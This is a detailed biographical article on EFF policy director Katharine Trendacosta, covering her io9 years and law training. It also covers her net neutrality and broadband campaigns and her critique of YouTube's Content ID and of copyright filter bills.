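# Katharine Trendacosta: From io9 Writer to EFF Director of Policy and Advocacy

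## Career: io9, law school and the rise to director at EFF

Katharine Trendacosta is Director of Policy and Advocacy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that litigates and campaigns on digital rights. She coordinates its campaigns on federal law and policy. She has degrees in history and law, and before EFF she was a writer and editor at io9, a website about science and science fiction. Most of her policy writing appears on Deeplinks, EFF's blog. It covers net neutrality, copyright and online platforms, and, more recently, generative AI.

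EFF was founded in 1990. In a self-description reprinted by the Center for Justice and Accountability, it says it works through impact litigation (lawsuits chosen because their outcome will matter to many people besides the parties), policy analysis, grassroots activism and technology development. Its programmers maintain tools such as Privacy Badger, a browser extension that stops companies from tracking people around the web and has over three million users by EFF's count.

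Trendacosta has a law degree and works mostly on legal subjects, but she is part of EFF's Activism team. Other staff run the court cases on those subjects. Mitch Stoltz, for instance, directs intellectual property litigation. Hayley Tsukayama, the Director of State Affairs, handles state legislation. Trendacosta handles federal campaigning, and much of her published work explains a bill or rule to people who might then write to their representatives about it.

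### io9 and law school

Trendacosta earned a BA in history from Columbia University and a law degree (JD) from the University of Southern California's Gould School of Law. In law school she worked with the Intellectual Property and Technology Law Clinic, where students handle matters for clients under a lawyer's supervision, so she had some practical experience in the field before she graduated.

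Her other training was at io9. Annalee Newitz and Charlie Jane Anders founded the site in 2008 for Gawker Media, a company that owned more than a dozen blogs. In *We came from the future*, Newitz recalls pitching it to Gawker's founder as something like *OMNI*, a 1970s magazine that mixed science journalism with science fiction, and puts its later readership at over 10 million a month. According to a profile by the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT (2015), Newitz had spent a year as a policy analyst at EFF before founding io9. Trendacosta later went from io9 to EFF.

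Trendacosta introduced herself to io9's readers in a short post when she joined the staff, *I'm Katharine Trendacosta, io9's New Night Editor. Come Say Hi!* She was the site's first night editor, working full-time for "night owls and people in time zones where it's actually day". She said readers might already know her from "Morning Spoilers", io9's regular round-up of plot leaks and news about forthcoming films and television, or from other pieces she had written for the site "over the last few years". She had previously worked as a culture researcher. Every night, she planned to cover science, science fiction, futurism and whatever else was "generally cool or nerdy". She said she came "unapologetically from the fandom side of the Internet", having spent her middle school years largely on *Star Trek* fansites.

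The post also mentions that she had graduated from law school the week before. It is undated, but US law schools hold their graduations in May, and the year was most probably 2014. The post links to her article on why American colleges make their graduates wear such "dorky hats", a natural topic for a history graduate who had just worn one.

This chronology can be reconciled with her official EFF biography, which says that her experience in media led her to law school, where she hoped to learn more about copyright and fair use. The biography suggests that io9 came before law school, while the post puts the full-time job after the degree, but she was writing for io9 well before it hired her full-time. A JD normally takes three years, so "the last few years" must overlap with her time at USC and may reach back before it. It is unclear whether the experience that led her to law school was early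 work for io9 or something else in media. Either would explain an interest in copyright. Writers who cover films and television for fans regularly use stills, trailers and dialogue that belong to studios, and they depend on the rules about how much of that material anyone may reuse.

While she was on the staff, Gawker merged io9 with Gizmodo, its technology blog. According to Wikipedia's *io9*, one reason was to coordinate what the two sites published, since Gawker estimated that about 12% of their content overlapped. Gawker first combined the staffs, 11 people from io9 and 22 from Gizmodo, under Newitz. The sites merged at the end of 2015, though Newitz dates this to 2016. io9 became a section of Gizmodo but kept its name and logo.

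By then Trendacosta's title had changed. The masthead in io9's *We Come from the Future* lists her as one of five contributing reporters. That page is also undated, but it still lists Anders, who announced her departure in April 2016, as editor-in-chief, and it omits two long-serving writers who left at the end of August 2015. Trendacosta was therefore still at io9 at some point between those dates. It is less clear when she left, because her EFF biographies say only that she spent "many years" there.

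### From policy analyst to director

The same biographies don't include the date she joined EFF either, but it was most likely in 2018. Her earliest known title there is policy analyst, which appears on *Katharine Trendacosta*, her author page on the progressive news site Common Dreams.

The record is firmer from 2021, because dated copies of EFF's staff page survive. On 5 November 2021 EFF listed her as Associate Director of Policy and Activism, focusing on intellectual property, net neutrality, fair use, free speech online and intermediary liability. It also described her as "excited to be melding both her legal and writing background". EFF later removed that line and added more subjects to the list.

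Trendacosta's role grew before she was promoted to director. In SXSW's *Katharine Trendacosta*, her speaker biography for the 2022 South by Southwest festival, she is still Associate Director, but competition and broadband access have joined her areas of expertise, and she now "coordinates EFF's federal activism". Both subjects were new to her biography but not to EFF. In November 2021 they appeared in the entry for Ernesto Falcon, then its senior legislative counsel, who represented the organisation before Congress and state legislatures. Both bear on net neutrality, since rules against blocking or slowing traffic matter most where a household has only one provider to choose from.

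EFF promoted Trendacosta from Associate Director to Director of Policy and Advocacy sometime between 6 December 2022 and 19 April 2024. Several colleagues also changed titles in that period. The deputy managing director became Managing Director for Advocacy, Stoltz went from Competition Director to IP Litigation Director, and Tsukayama rose from senior legislative activist to an associate directorship. Trendacosta's new title may well have been part of a general reorganisation. Her listed areas of expertise stayed the same and she was already coordinating the federal work, so the promotion seems to have mainly recognised the job she was already doing.

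She held the same post in August 2026, with the same list of subjects. The list does not include AI, although she has been writing about AI and copyright for EFF. She has also continued to work as a journalist. The 2021 version of her biography mentioned only occasional pieces for io9's sister sites Deadspin, Jezebel and Gizmodo. Versions since 2024 also name Vice and Defector, which former Deadspin writers set up in 2020.

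### The legal ideas behind her work

Fair use, the subject that EFF says drew her to law school, is the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The statute lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as typical purposes, but none of them automatically qualifies. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original work; how much of it was used; and the effect on the market for the original. Nobody can be fully certain that a use is fair until a judge rules, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

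A case from *Star Trek* fandom, which Trendacosta grew up in, shows the limits of fair use. In 2014 Axanar Productions released *Prelude to Axanar*, a 20-minute documentary-style film set in the *Star Trek* universe. *Of Klingons and Copyrights* (2017), an account of the dispute by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, puts the film's cost at over $100,000, which the makers had raised from fans. Its success brought in more than $1 million for a feature-length sequel. Paramount and CBS, which owned the rights, sued in December 2015, and the fair use defence failed. A fake documentary set inside a fictional world does not by itself criticise or parody that world, even if fans make it. A reviewer who shows thirty seconds of a *Star Trek* film to explain what is wrong with it has a much stronger fair use defence.

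Most people who reuse copyrighted material never end up in court. They post it on a platform, and what happens next depends on intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of a service for what its users post. Suppose a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant. The owner can sue the customer, but Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents the owner from suing the review site for hosting it. Without that protection, the site would have good reason to delete any review that drew a complaint, even a true one, because it has little to gain from defending the review.

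Section 230 does not cover copyright. For copyright claims, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 set up a system known as notice and takedown. A copyright holder sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the allegedly infringing material. If the platform removes the material promptly and meets some other conditions, such as having a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, it owes no damages for what its user did. In the case of the reviewer with the thirty-second clip, the studio sends a notice and the video site takes the review down without a judge having considered whether the clip was fair use. The site has no duty to consider that question itself.

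The reviewer can respond with a counter-notice, a formal request to restore the material that states, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The site passes this on to the studio and must restore the video between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the studio files a lawsuit. Although both sides file similar forms, the reviewer takes on more risk, having to accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and provide a name and address that the studio can use to serve a lawsuit. Many people with a good case will prefer to leave the video down. Even an unfounded notice can keep a review offline for two weeks or more, which may be the only time people are interested in reading about the film. Automated systems such as YouTube's filter, which Trendacosta later studied, add private rules to this procedure.

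Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must not block, slow or favour lawful traffic. Without it, a cable company that provides a town's internet access and also owns a film streaming service could slow down a rival service until viewers gave up on it, or charge the rival for delivery at normal speed. The company may still sell faster and slower connections at different prices, as long as customers decide how to use them. Broadband access, one of the subjects added to Trendacosta's list in 2022, is the question of whether people can get a fast and affordable connection at all.

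## Net neutrality and broadband campaigns

By May 2018 Trendacosta, then a policy analyst, was campaigning for EFF against the repeal of the federal net neutrality rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, had voted 3–2 for the repeal in December 2017. Most of her 2018 posts are short appeals asking readers to contact a legislator before a particular vote. From 2020 she wrote more about why many households have so little choice of broadband provider and what kind of network public money should build. EFF colleagues worked on the same subjects, and some EFF posts, including its reviews of 2018 and 2019, have no confirmed author.

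### How the law classifies broadband

In her 2018 posts, Trendacosta asks for the return of the Open Internet Order, which the FCC adopted in 2015. The order's rules depended on whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under federal communications law. A telecommunications service carries whatever the customer wants to send or receive, unchanged, as a telephone line does. An information service lets the customer store, process or retrieve information, as voicemail does. Companies that offer telecommunications services are common carriers, which must treat customers fairly and equally, so the FCC can ban them from blocking traffic, deliberately slowing it or selling priority to websites. Congress has barred the agency from regulating information services as common carriers.

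The FCC had classified broadband as an information service but still imposed neutrality rules, and it lost in court, most recently in January 2014. EFF then urged it to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service, and millions of people wrote to the agency, according to EFF's *Net Neutrality* (2025). The FCC reclassified broadband in 2015. The 2017 repeal reversed this, removing both the bans and their legal basis.

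Much of the argument over net neutrality is about what a cable company does when a customer watches a film on Netflix. The FCC reasoned in 2017 that because a broadband connection lets people download films, the company selling the connection provides an information service. In a court brief for 130 technologists, EFF (2018) replied that Netflix provides the film and the cable company only carries it.

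Netflix had already been at the centre of a dispute over how providers carry video. It competes with the television packages that cable companies sell, and in 2013 much of its traffic reached their customers through Cogent, which carries data between networks. As traffic grew, Cogent and the providers needed to add capacity where their networks met. When one of those connections filled up, data arrived late or went missing, and films could blur or stall even if the customer's own line was working well. beSpacific's *EFF Explains Research on How Internet Users Were Caught in Traffic Slowdown* describes nine months of degraded connections to Cogent, from May 2013 to February 2014, for customers of Comcast, Verizon, AT&T and two other large providers. Companies like Cogent accused the providers of refusing to upgrade unless they were paid well above the cost of the work, while the providers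 blamed the volume of Netflix video. Much of the congestion eased once Netflix paid the providers.

Techdirt reported that people disagreed about whether the providers had let the connections deteriorate on purpose. Either way, a provider can slow a rival's service by not adding capacity, without interfering with the rival's data. A ban on throttling alone would not prevent this, so Trendacosta later drew attention to a provision on network connections in California's bill.

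### The 2018 vote in Congress

The first attempt to reverse the repeal used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn a recent agency rule by a simple majority. The act suited the Senate's Democratic minority because any 30 senators can use it to force a vote. On 16 May 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to restore the rules. All 49 members of the Democratic caucus voted in favour, along with the Republicans Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Lisa Murkowski, according to ABA Journal's *Senate votes to save net neutrality*.

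Trendacosta signed the email that EFF sent its supporters after the vote. She warned that the repeal would take effect on 11 June and that Congress had limited time to act, and asked supporters to press their House representatives to follow the Senate. She argued that ending net neutrality benefited only companies such as Comcast and AT&T. She did not mention that President Trump would also have to sign the resolution, which made it less likely to succeed than readers might have thought.

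Supporters in the House needed 218 signatures to force a vote on the resolution but had 180 by the end of the year, so the House never voted on it. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposed the 2015 rules, argued that the resolution would not have worked even if Congress had passed it, because the Congressional Review Act covers only "rules" and the FCC's classification decisions were "orders". No court had to decide the point. In April 2019 the House, which by then had a Democratic majority, voted 232–190 for a bill to make the 2015 protections permanent, but the Senate did not take it up.

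### California's S.B. 822

By the end of 2018, four states had passed their own net neutrality laws and six had executive orders that barred the state from buying internet service from companies that violated net neutrality, according to EFF. California's bill, S.B. 822, was the strongest. It passed the state Senate 23–12, but an Assembly committee then stripped out its main protections. Legislators restored them after a public campaign.

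Trendacosta covered the final votes on S.B. 822 in two Deeplinks posts. EFF (2018) published the first, *You Did It*, after the Assembly passed the bill 61–18 on 30 August. It has no visible byline, but press reports quoted lines from it as hers. She explained that the Senate would have to vote again because the bill's text had changed since the first Senate vote, and she asked Californians to contact their state senators. The Senate approved the bill 27–12 the next day.

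Her second post, EFF's *Victory California Passes Net Neutrality Bill* (2018), made a fuller argument, and the San Diego Free Press reprinted it under her name. She asked Californians to write to Governor Jerry Brown, and readers everywhere to keep pressing the House. She also explained how S.B. 822 went beyond banning blocking, throttling and paid priority. It stopped providers from getting around those bans at the points where other networks connect to theirs, the problem in the Netflix dispute. It also restricted zero-rating, the practice of not counting certain apps towards a customer's data limit.

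A phone company might sell a plan with five gigabytes of data a month and exempt its own video service from the limit, a practice called zero-rating. A customer could then watch that service all month, but a few hours of a rival's films would use up the allowance. Under S.B. 822 the company could exempt all video services, but not only its own or only one that had paid. Trendacosta compared selective exemptions to paid priority, since both favour companies that pay or that the provider owns. Providers opposed this part of the bill, and she replied that selective zero-rating disproportionately affects people on lower incomes. Customers with small data plans gain the most from free data, but are also the easiest to steer towards the provider's preferred service.

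The providers mainly argued that net neutrality made it impossible to invest in better networks. Trendacosta answered that they "make plenty of money". This is a weak reply, because a profitable company may still cancel a project if a new rule lowers the return it expects. Her criticism of the campaign against the bill was stronger. Lobbying groups had made automated calls that gave the bill's number without mentioning net neutrality. They also claimed, without evidence according to Trendacosta, that the bill would raise prices by $30.

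Her most striking example was Verizon's treatment of the Santa Clara County fire department. While the department was helping to fight what was then the largest wildfire in California's history, Verizon slowed the data on its "unlimited" plan and told it to buy a more expensive one. According to EFF's review of 2018, the connection dropped to dial-up speeds and the recommended plan cost twice as much. Verizon had slowed all the department's data rather than favouring one website over another, so this was not a typical breach of net neutrality. Trendacosta claimed only that the FCC could have investigated under the 2015 order. The case supports her argument that someone should oversee broadband companies, but it provides little evidence about the effects of paid priority or zero-rating.

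Brown signed S.B. 822 on 30 September 2018, and the US Justice Department sued California the same night. The FCC's repeal order had forbidden states to pass their own net neutrality laws. EFF argued that an agency that gives up its power to regulate a subject cannot stop states from regulating it. California agreed not to enforce the law while *Mozilla v. FCC*, the main lawsuit against the repeal, was before the federal appeals court in Washington.

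In October 2019 the court upheld most of the repeal, including the classification of broadband as an information service, but struck down the ban on state laws. It also ordered the FCC to reconsider the repeal's effect on public safety, an issue the Santa Clara case had helped raise. In 2021 a federal judge declined to block S.B. 822, and in January 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision. EFF had joined the ACLU and others in a brief supporting the state, according to EFF's *California's Net Neutrality Law*.

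### Whether the repeal did harm

The case for repeal was based on light regulation as well as investment. Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman who led the repeal, and his majority expected competition and general consumer protection law to restrain providers. A year later, Pai told an interviewer that "the internet remains free and open", as Next TV's *D.C. Marks Anniversary of Restoring Internet Freedom Order* reported. The libertarian magazine Reason (2018) mocked predictions of disaster and noted that internet speeds had risen by 40% during 2018.

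Higher average speeds do not show that providers treated all traffic alike, since a network can get faster overall while one service on it gets slower. But the higher speeds do count against the more dramatic warnings. In Stanford Law School's *Net Neutrality Is Back*, even Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who supports net neutrality, said most people probably did not notice the effects of the repeal.

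Dampier (2018), in *Net Neutrality… Violated*, described some evidence of throttling. Researchers at three universities used an app to test how mobile networks handled different kinds of traffic, and they concluded that nearly every US wireless carrier was slowing some of it, including video. Because they collected data both before and after the repeal, this finding alone does not show that the repeal caused the slowing.

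After the Santa Clara incident, Trendacosta wrote that only Verizon's promise prevented a repeat elsewhere, an argument that did not depend on immediate damage. Companies also had reasons to behave well in 2018 that might not last. *Wired*'s Klint Finley, quoted in Reason, suggested that any flagrant violation would have helped those who wanted the rules back. A quiet first year is therefore weak evidence of what providers would do once they no longer expected new rules.

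### Competition and broadband access

In her California posts, Trendacosta had already argued that most customers of the large providers had no alternative. If their provider slows Netflix, these customers can only complain. Her later posts discussed why they had no alternative.

The Benton Institute, a foundation that follows communications policy, lists three of these posts under her name. One is about Frontier, a telephone and internet company that filed for bankruptcy in April 2020. Trendacosta wrote that the company had already earned its reputation for mismanagement, and treated its bankruptcy as evidence that large providers choose not to build fibre-optic lines for much of the country.

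In *The Future Is in Symmetrical, High-Speed Internet Speeds*, from July 2021, Trendacosta wrote about Congress's upcoming decision on how fast a connection had to be to qualify for broadband subsidies. One proposal was 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads, which cable networks could meet. She wanted 100 in both directions. A one-gigabyte video takes nearly seven minutes to upload at 20 megabits per second and 80 seconds at 100.

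Her larger argument, published by EFF, was that only fibre could deliver the higher standard, and that it had plenty of capacity to spare. If the government paid for slower networks, she argued, it would have to pay again when they became inadequate. She accused the cable companies of wanting a definition that required less of them.

Two months earlier, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, had argued the opposite in its *Broadband Myth Series* (2021). It said that requiring equal speeds would leave less money for remote homes and for helping people afford a connection, but ITIF agreed that the existing upload standard of 3 megabits was too low. The disagreement was largely about whether to connect more homes now or build networks that would last longer. Congress settled on 100/20 in the infrastructure law it passed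 that November.

Trendacosta also discussed access in July 2021 at an online event that EFF (2021) held with Gigi Sohn, a former FCC adviser. A few months later, President Biden nominated Sohn to the commission. In *The Internet Needs Fair Rules of the Road – and Competitive Drivers*, Trendacosta welcomed the administration's nominations to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. She hoped both agencies would stop providers from using their position as gatekeepers to favour some services over others.

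Her claim about the lack of choice has since become easier to dispute. *Broadband Convergence Is Creating More Competition*, an ITIF report by Scherer and Kane (2025), argues that home internet over mobile networks and satellites now competes with cable and fibre, and that customers are switching. These alternatives were much less developed in 2018. More competition weakens her argument but doesn't refute it, because Netflix can still reach a household only through the provider that household has chosen.

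### The 2024 rules and the 2025 ruling

The FCC took much longer to act than Trendacosta had hoped. The Senate never confirmed Sohn, who withdrew in March 2023, and the commission remained split 2–2 until that September. With a Democratic majority, it voted 3–2 on 25 April 2024 to classify broadband as a telecommunications service again and restore the bans.

Those rules never took effect. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended them in August 2024 and struck them down on 2 January 2025, holding that broadband is an information service. Earlier courts had upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal because they deferred to the FCC's reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the law itself. Its ruling makes it much harder for a future FCC to restore the rules by reclassifying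 broadband. In August 2025 several advocacy groups that had defended the 2024 order said they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. The surest way to bring the rules back is now an act of Congress, which Trendacosta was asking readers to support in 2018.

The Sixth Circuit's decision did not strike down any state law, so California's S.B. 822 and the laws in Washington, Oregon and Vermont remained enforceable. Unless a later court ruling or statute has displaced them, protection in late 2026 depends on where a customer lives. If a provider slows a rival's video service, a Californian can rely on S.B. 822, but customers in states without such a law have no equivalent federal rule.

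## Copyright filters, takedowns and online platforms

In December 2020 EFF published *Unfiltered*, Trendacosta's white paper on YouTube's Content ID, an upload filter that compares uploads with a reference database and blocks matches, flags them or redirects their revenue. In Gizmodo's *YouTube’s Copyright Filter Is Crushing Video Critique*, published that month, Trendacosta described the paper as the result of a year's research. She argued that Content ID had in practice replaced fair use on YouTube with stricter private rules. Some in Congress wanted to make filters compulsory, and she wanted legislators to know how the best-funded one worked.

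### How Content ID works

YouTube lets only approved rightsholders use Content ID, mainly large ones such as film studios and record labels. They supply reference files, such as a complete film or a recording of a song. The software compares each upload with these files and rechecks older videos when the database or the software changes. If a few seconds of a video resemble part of a reference file, the software places a claim on the video, usually before anyone at the studio or label has seen it.

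The rightsholder chooses in advance whether a claim will block the video, take its advertising revenue or track its viewing figures, and can choose differently for different countries. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim usually affects only the video, not the uploader's channel. The uploader can accept the claim, cut or mute the claimed part, or dispute it.

The rightsholder has 30 days to respond to a dispute by releasing the claim or reinstating it, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. If the rightsholder does not reply, the claim expires. An uploader who loses the dispute may be able to appeal. If the uploader appeals, the rightsholder has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request under the DMCA, the law that established notice and takedown. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a copyright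 strike. After three strikes within 90 days, YouTube can terminate the channel and remove all its videos. Rightsholders can also skip these steps and file a removal request at any time.

Suppose a critic posts a ten-minute review of a thriller that includes 14 seconds of a car chase, to show that the editing makes the scene impossible to follow. Content ID matches the 14 seconds to the studio's reference file and, depending on the studio's settings, blocks the review or sends its advertising revenue to the studio. The critic has a strong fair use defence because the clip is short, it illustrates a criticism, and nobody would watch it instead of the film. The law does not count ticket sales lost to the review's criticism as harm to the film's market.

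If a fan uploads the same 14 seconds with no commentary, Content ID finds the same match, although the fan has a much weaker defence. The legal difference lies in the rest of the critic's video, which matches nothing in the database. Software that also analysed the commentary might identify fair use more accurately, but fair use has no fixed limit in seconds, and only a court can settle a disputed case.

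The critic can first raise fair use by disputing the claim, and the studio whose film the critic panned then decides whether to accept the argument. The studio must consider fair use before filing a removal request, but a federal appeals court held in *Lenz v. Universal* that a sincere belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. A judge considers fair use only if the critic sends a counter-notice and the studio sues.

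### What the video makers told her

For the white paper, Trendacosta read YouTube's documentation, a 2018 Google report on piracy and other people's research. Between July and September 2020 she also interviewed four video makers and two of their colleagues. Three of the video makers became case studies: Harry Brewis, who makes video essays as "hbomberguy"; Todd Nathanson, who reviews music as "Todd in the Shadows"; and Lindsay Ellis, a film critic and novelist. Their channels had between 300,000 and just over a million subscribers. The fourth video maker, Chris Person, had rebuilt his channel after losing his job at the video game site Kotaku.

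Brewis had the most trouble with a two-and-a-half-hour critique of the animated series *RWBY*. He tested it in 20-minute pieces, which all passed, but the full version drew one or two matches. Each time he cut the claimed clips and uploaded the video again, Content ID matched others. The studio, Rooster Teeth, had set the system to block every match and expected critics to file a dispute, after which it would decide what to allow. Brewis instead shortened every clip to five seconds or less. The work took an extra week and a half, and he paid a lawyer $1,000 to check the clips.

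Nathanson took the opposite approach. Content ID flagged every one of his videos, and he let the record labels take the advertising money because his fans supported him directly through the subscription site Patreon. He told Trendacosta that he understood fair use, but "practically, it has absolutely no effect on what I do". Ellis left hundreds of claims unchallenged for years because she and her channel manager, Elisa Hansen, feared losing the channel. When they finally disputed the claims, they learned they could have been collecting the revenue all along.

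These interviews are good evidence that Content ID changes what some professional critics publish. Brewis and Nathanson chose clips for their length rather than for how well they illustrated a point, and Brewis had to cut material that his lawyer was checking for fair use. But six people are too few to show how common this is. All four video makers use other people's work as part of their job, unlike someone who uploads a wedding video with a pop song in the background. The paper cites no interviews with rightsholders or YouTube staff.

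The interviews are also not fully independent of one another, because the video makers said they learned how Content ID worked mostly from fellow YouTubers and may have shared the same mistaken beliefs. Their estimates of the longest safe clip ranged from five to ten seconds, and YouTube does not publish a figure. Trendacosta's claim that Content ID explains why YouTube has so few music critics rests largely on a tweet by Nathanson. The claim is plausible, since the software matches audio more readily than film clips, but she did not compare the number of music critics on YouTube with the number elsewhere.

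Trendacosta argued more broadly that YouTube's system depends on fear of the DMCA. Content ID flagged a New York University law school video of a panel on how experts compare songs in copyright cases, and even the school's specialists could not find out whether they would lose the channel if they lost a challenge. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation. Trendacosta also thought YouTube was making it easier to give in than to object, and in a January 2020 post for EFF she criticised a new tool that helped users cut claimed material out of their videos.

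### What YouTube's figures show

YouTube began publishing regular copyright figures a year after the white paper. The table combines numbers from EFF for early 2021, YouTube for late 2023, and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Period | Content ID claims | Share disputed | Disputes won by uploaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 772 million | under 1% | 60% |
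| July–December 2023 | 1.02 billion | 0.4% | 66% |
| All of 2025 | 2.50 billion | 0.51% | 67% |

In 2025, Content ID accounted for 99.48% of copyright actions on YouTube, and software made most of its claims without human involvement. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims and won about 8.7 million. An uploader wins when the rightsholder releases the claim or doesn't respond in time, so a win doesn't prove the claim was wrong.

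In *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, YouTube drew attention to how few disputes its automatic tools produce. The low dispute rate may mean that most claims are accurate. Many must be straightforward, such as those on videos that use a whole song as background music. An uploader who never expected to earn money also has little reason to object if the video stays up.

The 2023 figures give some support to Trendacosta's explanation that uploaders are afraid to object. After a rightsholder rejected a dispute, 94% of uploaders did not appeal, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. An appeal forces the rightsholder to either drop the claim or file a removal request, which can lead to a strike. Of the appeals that failed, 84% ended with the uploader cancelling the appeal or deleting the video, and 16% ended with a removal. Some of the uploaders who backed down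 may have realised that they were wrong, but others probably wanted to protect their channels.

The figures also don't capture the behaviour Brewis described. YouTube counts a claim as unchallenged if the uploader clears it by editing the video, so it counts a critic who cuts a lawful clip the same way as someone who accepts that the claim is right.

Fear is probably not the whole explanation, however. In 2025 uploaders challenged 9.9% of the removals that rightsholders requested through YouTube's public web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims, even though a counter-notice exposes them to a lawsuit. Part of the gap may be due to weaker requests, since anyone can use the form and YouTube judged more than 6% of requests likely false. But people also seem more willing to object when they lose the video than when they lose only the advertising revenue. Few disputes end up in court.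 In 2025 only 10,698 Content ID claims reached the point where the rightsholder had to sue to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Each explanation is probably true of some users. The two-thirds success rate doesn't show how many undisputed claims are wrong, because people with strong cases are the most likely to file a dispute. Finding out would require an independent review of a random sample of those claims that also checked whether the videos made fair use of the material.

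### The case for Content ID

Without Content ID, rightsholders would have to search YouTube for copies and request their removal one at a time. The system also gives them a reason to leave videos up, because they can take the revenue instead. They chose to do so for over 90% of claimed videos in 2025, and by December 2024 they had received more than $12 billion in total. For example, a dance video set to a hit song can stay online and earn money for the label without the dancer negotiating a licence.

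Trendacosta replied that critics have never had to give their wages to the companies they review. The $12 billion total does not show how much came from reviews and how much from dance videos or copies of whole songs. She cited an estimate by WatchMojo, a large YouTube channel, that rightsholders had taken about $2 billion from creators over six years, but WatchMojo had an interest in the dispute.

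Creative First, a website that campaigns for rightsholders, called EFF a "notorious Big Tech bulldog" and accused it of using fair use to make baseless attacks on filters. The "bulldog" label doesn't fit *Unfiltered* well, since most of the paper attacks YouTube, which Google owns.

Small artists complain instead that they cannot use Content ID themselves. Only 4,454 rightsholders used it in 2025, while 295,531 used the web form. YouTube says it limits access because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel supplied a broadcast containing NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

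### The CASE Act

Trendacosta opposed federal copyright bills before she wrote *Unfiltered*. The Copyright Alternative in Small-Claims Enforcement (CASE) Act proposed a tribunal inside the US Copyright Office for claims too small to justify a federal lawsuit. The tribunal could award up to $15,000 per work and $30,000 per case. People who received a claim could opt out, but could lose by default if they ignored it.

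In a 2018 post that Digital Scholarship excerpted under her name, Trendacosta objected that Copyright Office staff would decide the cases instead of judges, and that the office tended to put copyright holders' interests first. In TorrentFreak's *Tensions Rise as Copyright Small Claims Bill Moves Forward* (2019), she added that copyright trolls, who file large numbers of claims to extract settlements, would look for ordinary internet users who did not know to opt out.

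Supporters answered that the bill protected people from trolls better than the federal courts did. The Illusion of More, a blog that favours strong copyright, pointed out that the tribunal could impose a $5,000 penalty for a bad-faith claim, ban the claimant for a year and limit how many cases one party could file. Copyright Alliance's *Why is No One Talking About this Provision of the CASE Act?* noted that users could bring claims too. These rules would discourage trolls from filing baseless claims, but would do less for someone who had a good fair use defence and threw the letter away.

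The House passed the bill 410–6 in October 2019, and Congress made it law in the spending and Covid relief package of December 2020. The tribunal it created, the Copyright Claims Board, opened in June 2022. *Legal Affairs Committee Alert* (2022), from the science fiction and fantasy writers' association SFWA, welcomed the board as a way for members to enforce their rights outside the federal courts. When a YouTube uploader sends a counter-notice, YouTube may now accept a complaint to the board in place of a lawsuit.

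### Two attempts to require filters

On 22 December 2020, a day after Congress passed the CASE Act, Senator Thom Tillis released a draft Digital Copyright Act. Its main change was to replace notice and takedown with "notice and staydown". After removing a video, a site would also have to keep other copies from appearing.

Trendacosta argued in Gizmodo that sites could not comply with the draft without filters, although it did not mention them. A site with millions of uploads has no other practical way to recognise a film it has already removed. She noted that Google had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, and asked why anyone would expect a cheaper filter to work better. Few of YouTube's rivals could afford even that, so a law aimed at large platforms might protect YouTube, the largest, from competition.

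TorrentFreak's *The Digital Copyright Act Will Chill Innovation and Harm The Internet* reported that Tillis defended the draft as the product of a year of hearings and of comments from creators, user groups and technology companies. But Project DISCO's *DMCA Discussion Draft*, a critical article on a technology industry website, noted that the Copyright Office had recommended against notice and staydown in May 2020. Tillis never introduced the draft as a bill.

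In March 2022 Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy tried a narrower approach, the SMART Copyright Act. Every three years, the Copyright Office would choose a "technical measure" against infringement that online services would have to adopt. The measure would not have to be a filter, but Internet Archive (2022) said supporters had made clear that filtering was the aim.

Trendacosta's part in this campaign is harder to separate from her colleagues'. The Illusion of More's *Tedious Anti-Copyright Stance of EFF is Not About Protecting Anyone* responds to her by name, but the fullest statements of EFF's case have no visible byline. These statements repeat the argument from *Unfiltered* that the largest companies already have filters and smaller ones would bear the cost, and add that compulsory software could create security and privacy risks.

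The sponsors based their strongest argument on the DMCA. *Myths v. Facts*, from Senator Thom Tillis's office, said that Congress had given platforms immunity in 1998 on the understanding that they would work with rightsholders on standard technical measures, but that the two sides had adopted none in more than 20 years. Supporters also said the government could tailor the requirements to protect smaller services. This would reduce the cost to competitors, but it would not make filters better at distinguishing a review from a copy. The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2023.

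### Site blocking, Twitter and patents

Techdirt has reprinted several of Trendacosta's Deeplinks posts and collects them in *Katherine Trendacosta's Techdirt Profile*, which misspells her first name. In April 2024 she responded to the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, which had called for a law letting courts order internet providers to block entire websites. Congress had abandoned similar bills, SOPA and PIPA, after mass protests in 2012. She argued that blocking a whole site removes lawful material along with any infringing copies, and that studios could already demand the removal of individual copies. Studios want blocking mainly because takedown notices work poorly against foreign sites that ignore them.

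A year earlier, she had written about Twitter's plan to sell the blue ticks it had used to confirm people's identities. She argued that Twitter was useful more because journalists could tell whether a statement really came from a politician or a company than because of its number of users. Journalists could no longer rely on ticks for this if anyone could buy one, and impersonators had already exploited the ticks when Twitter first sold them.

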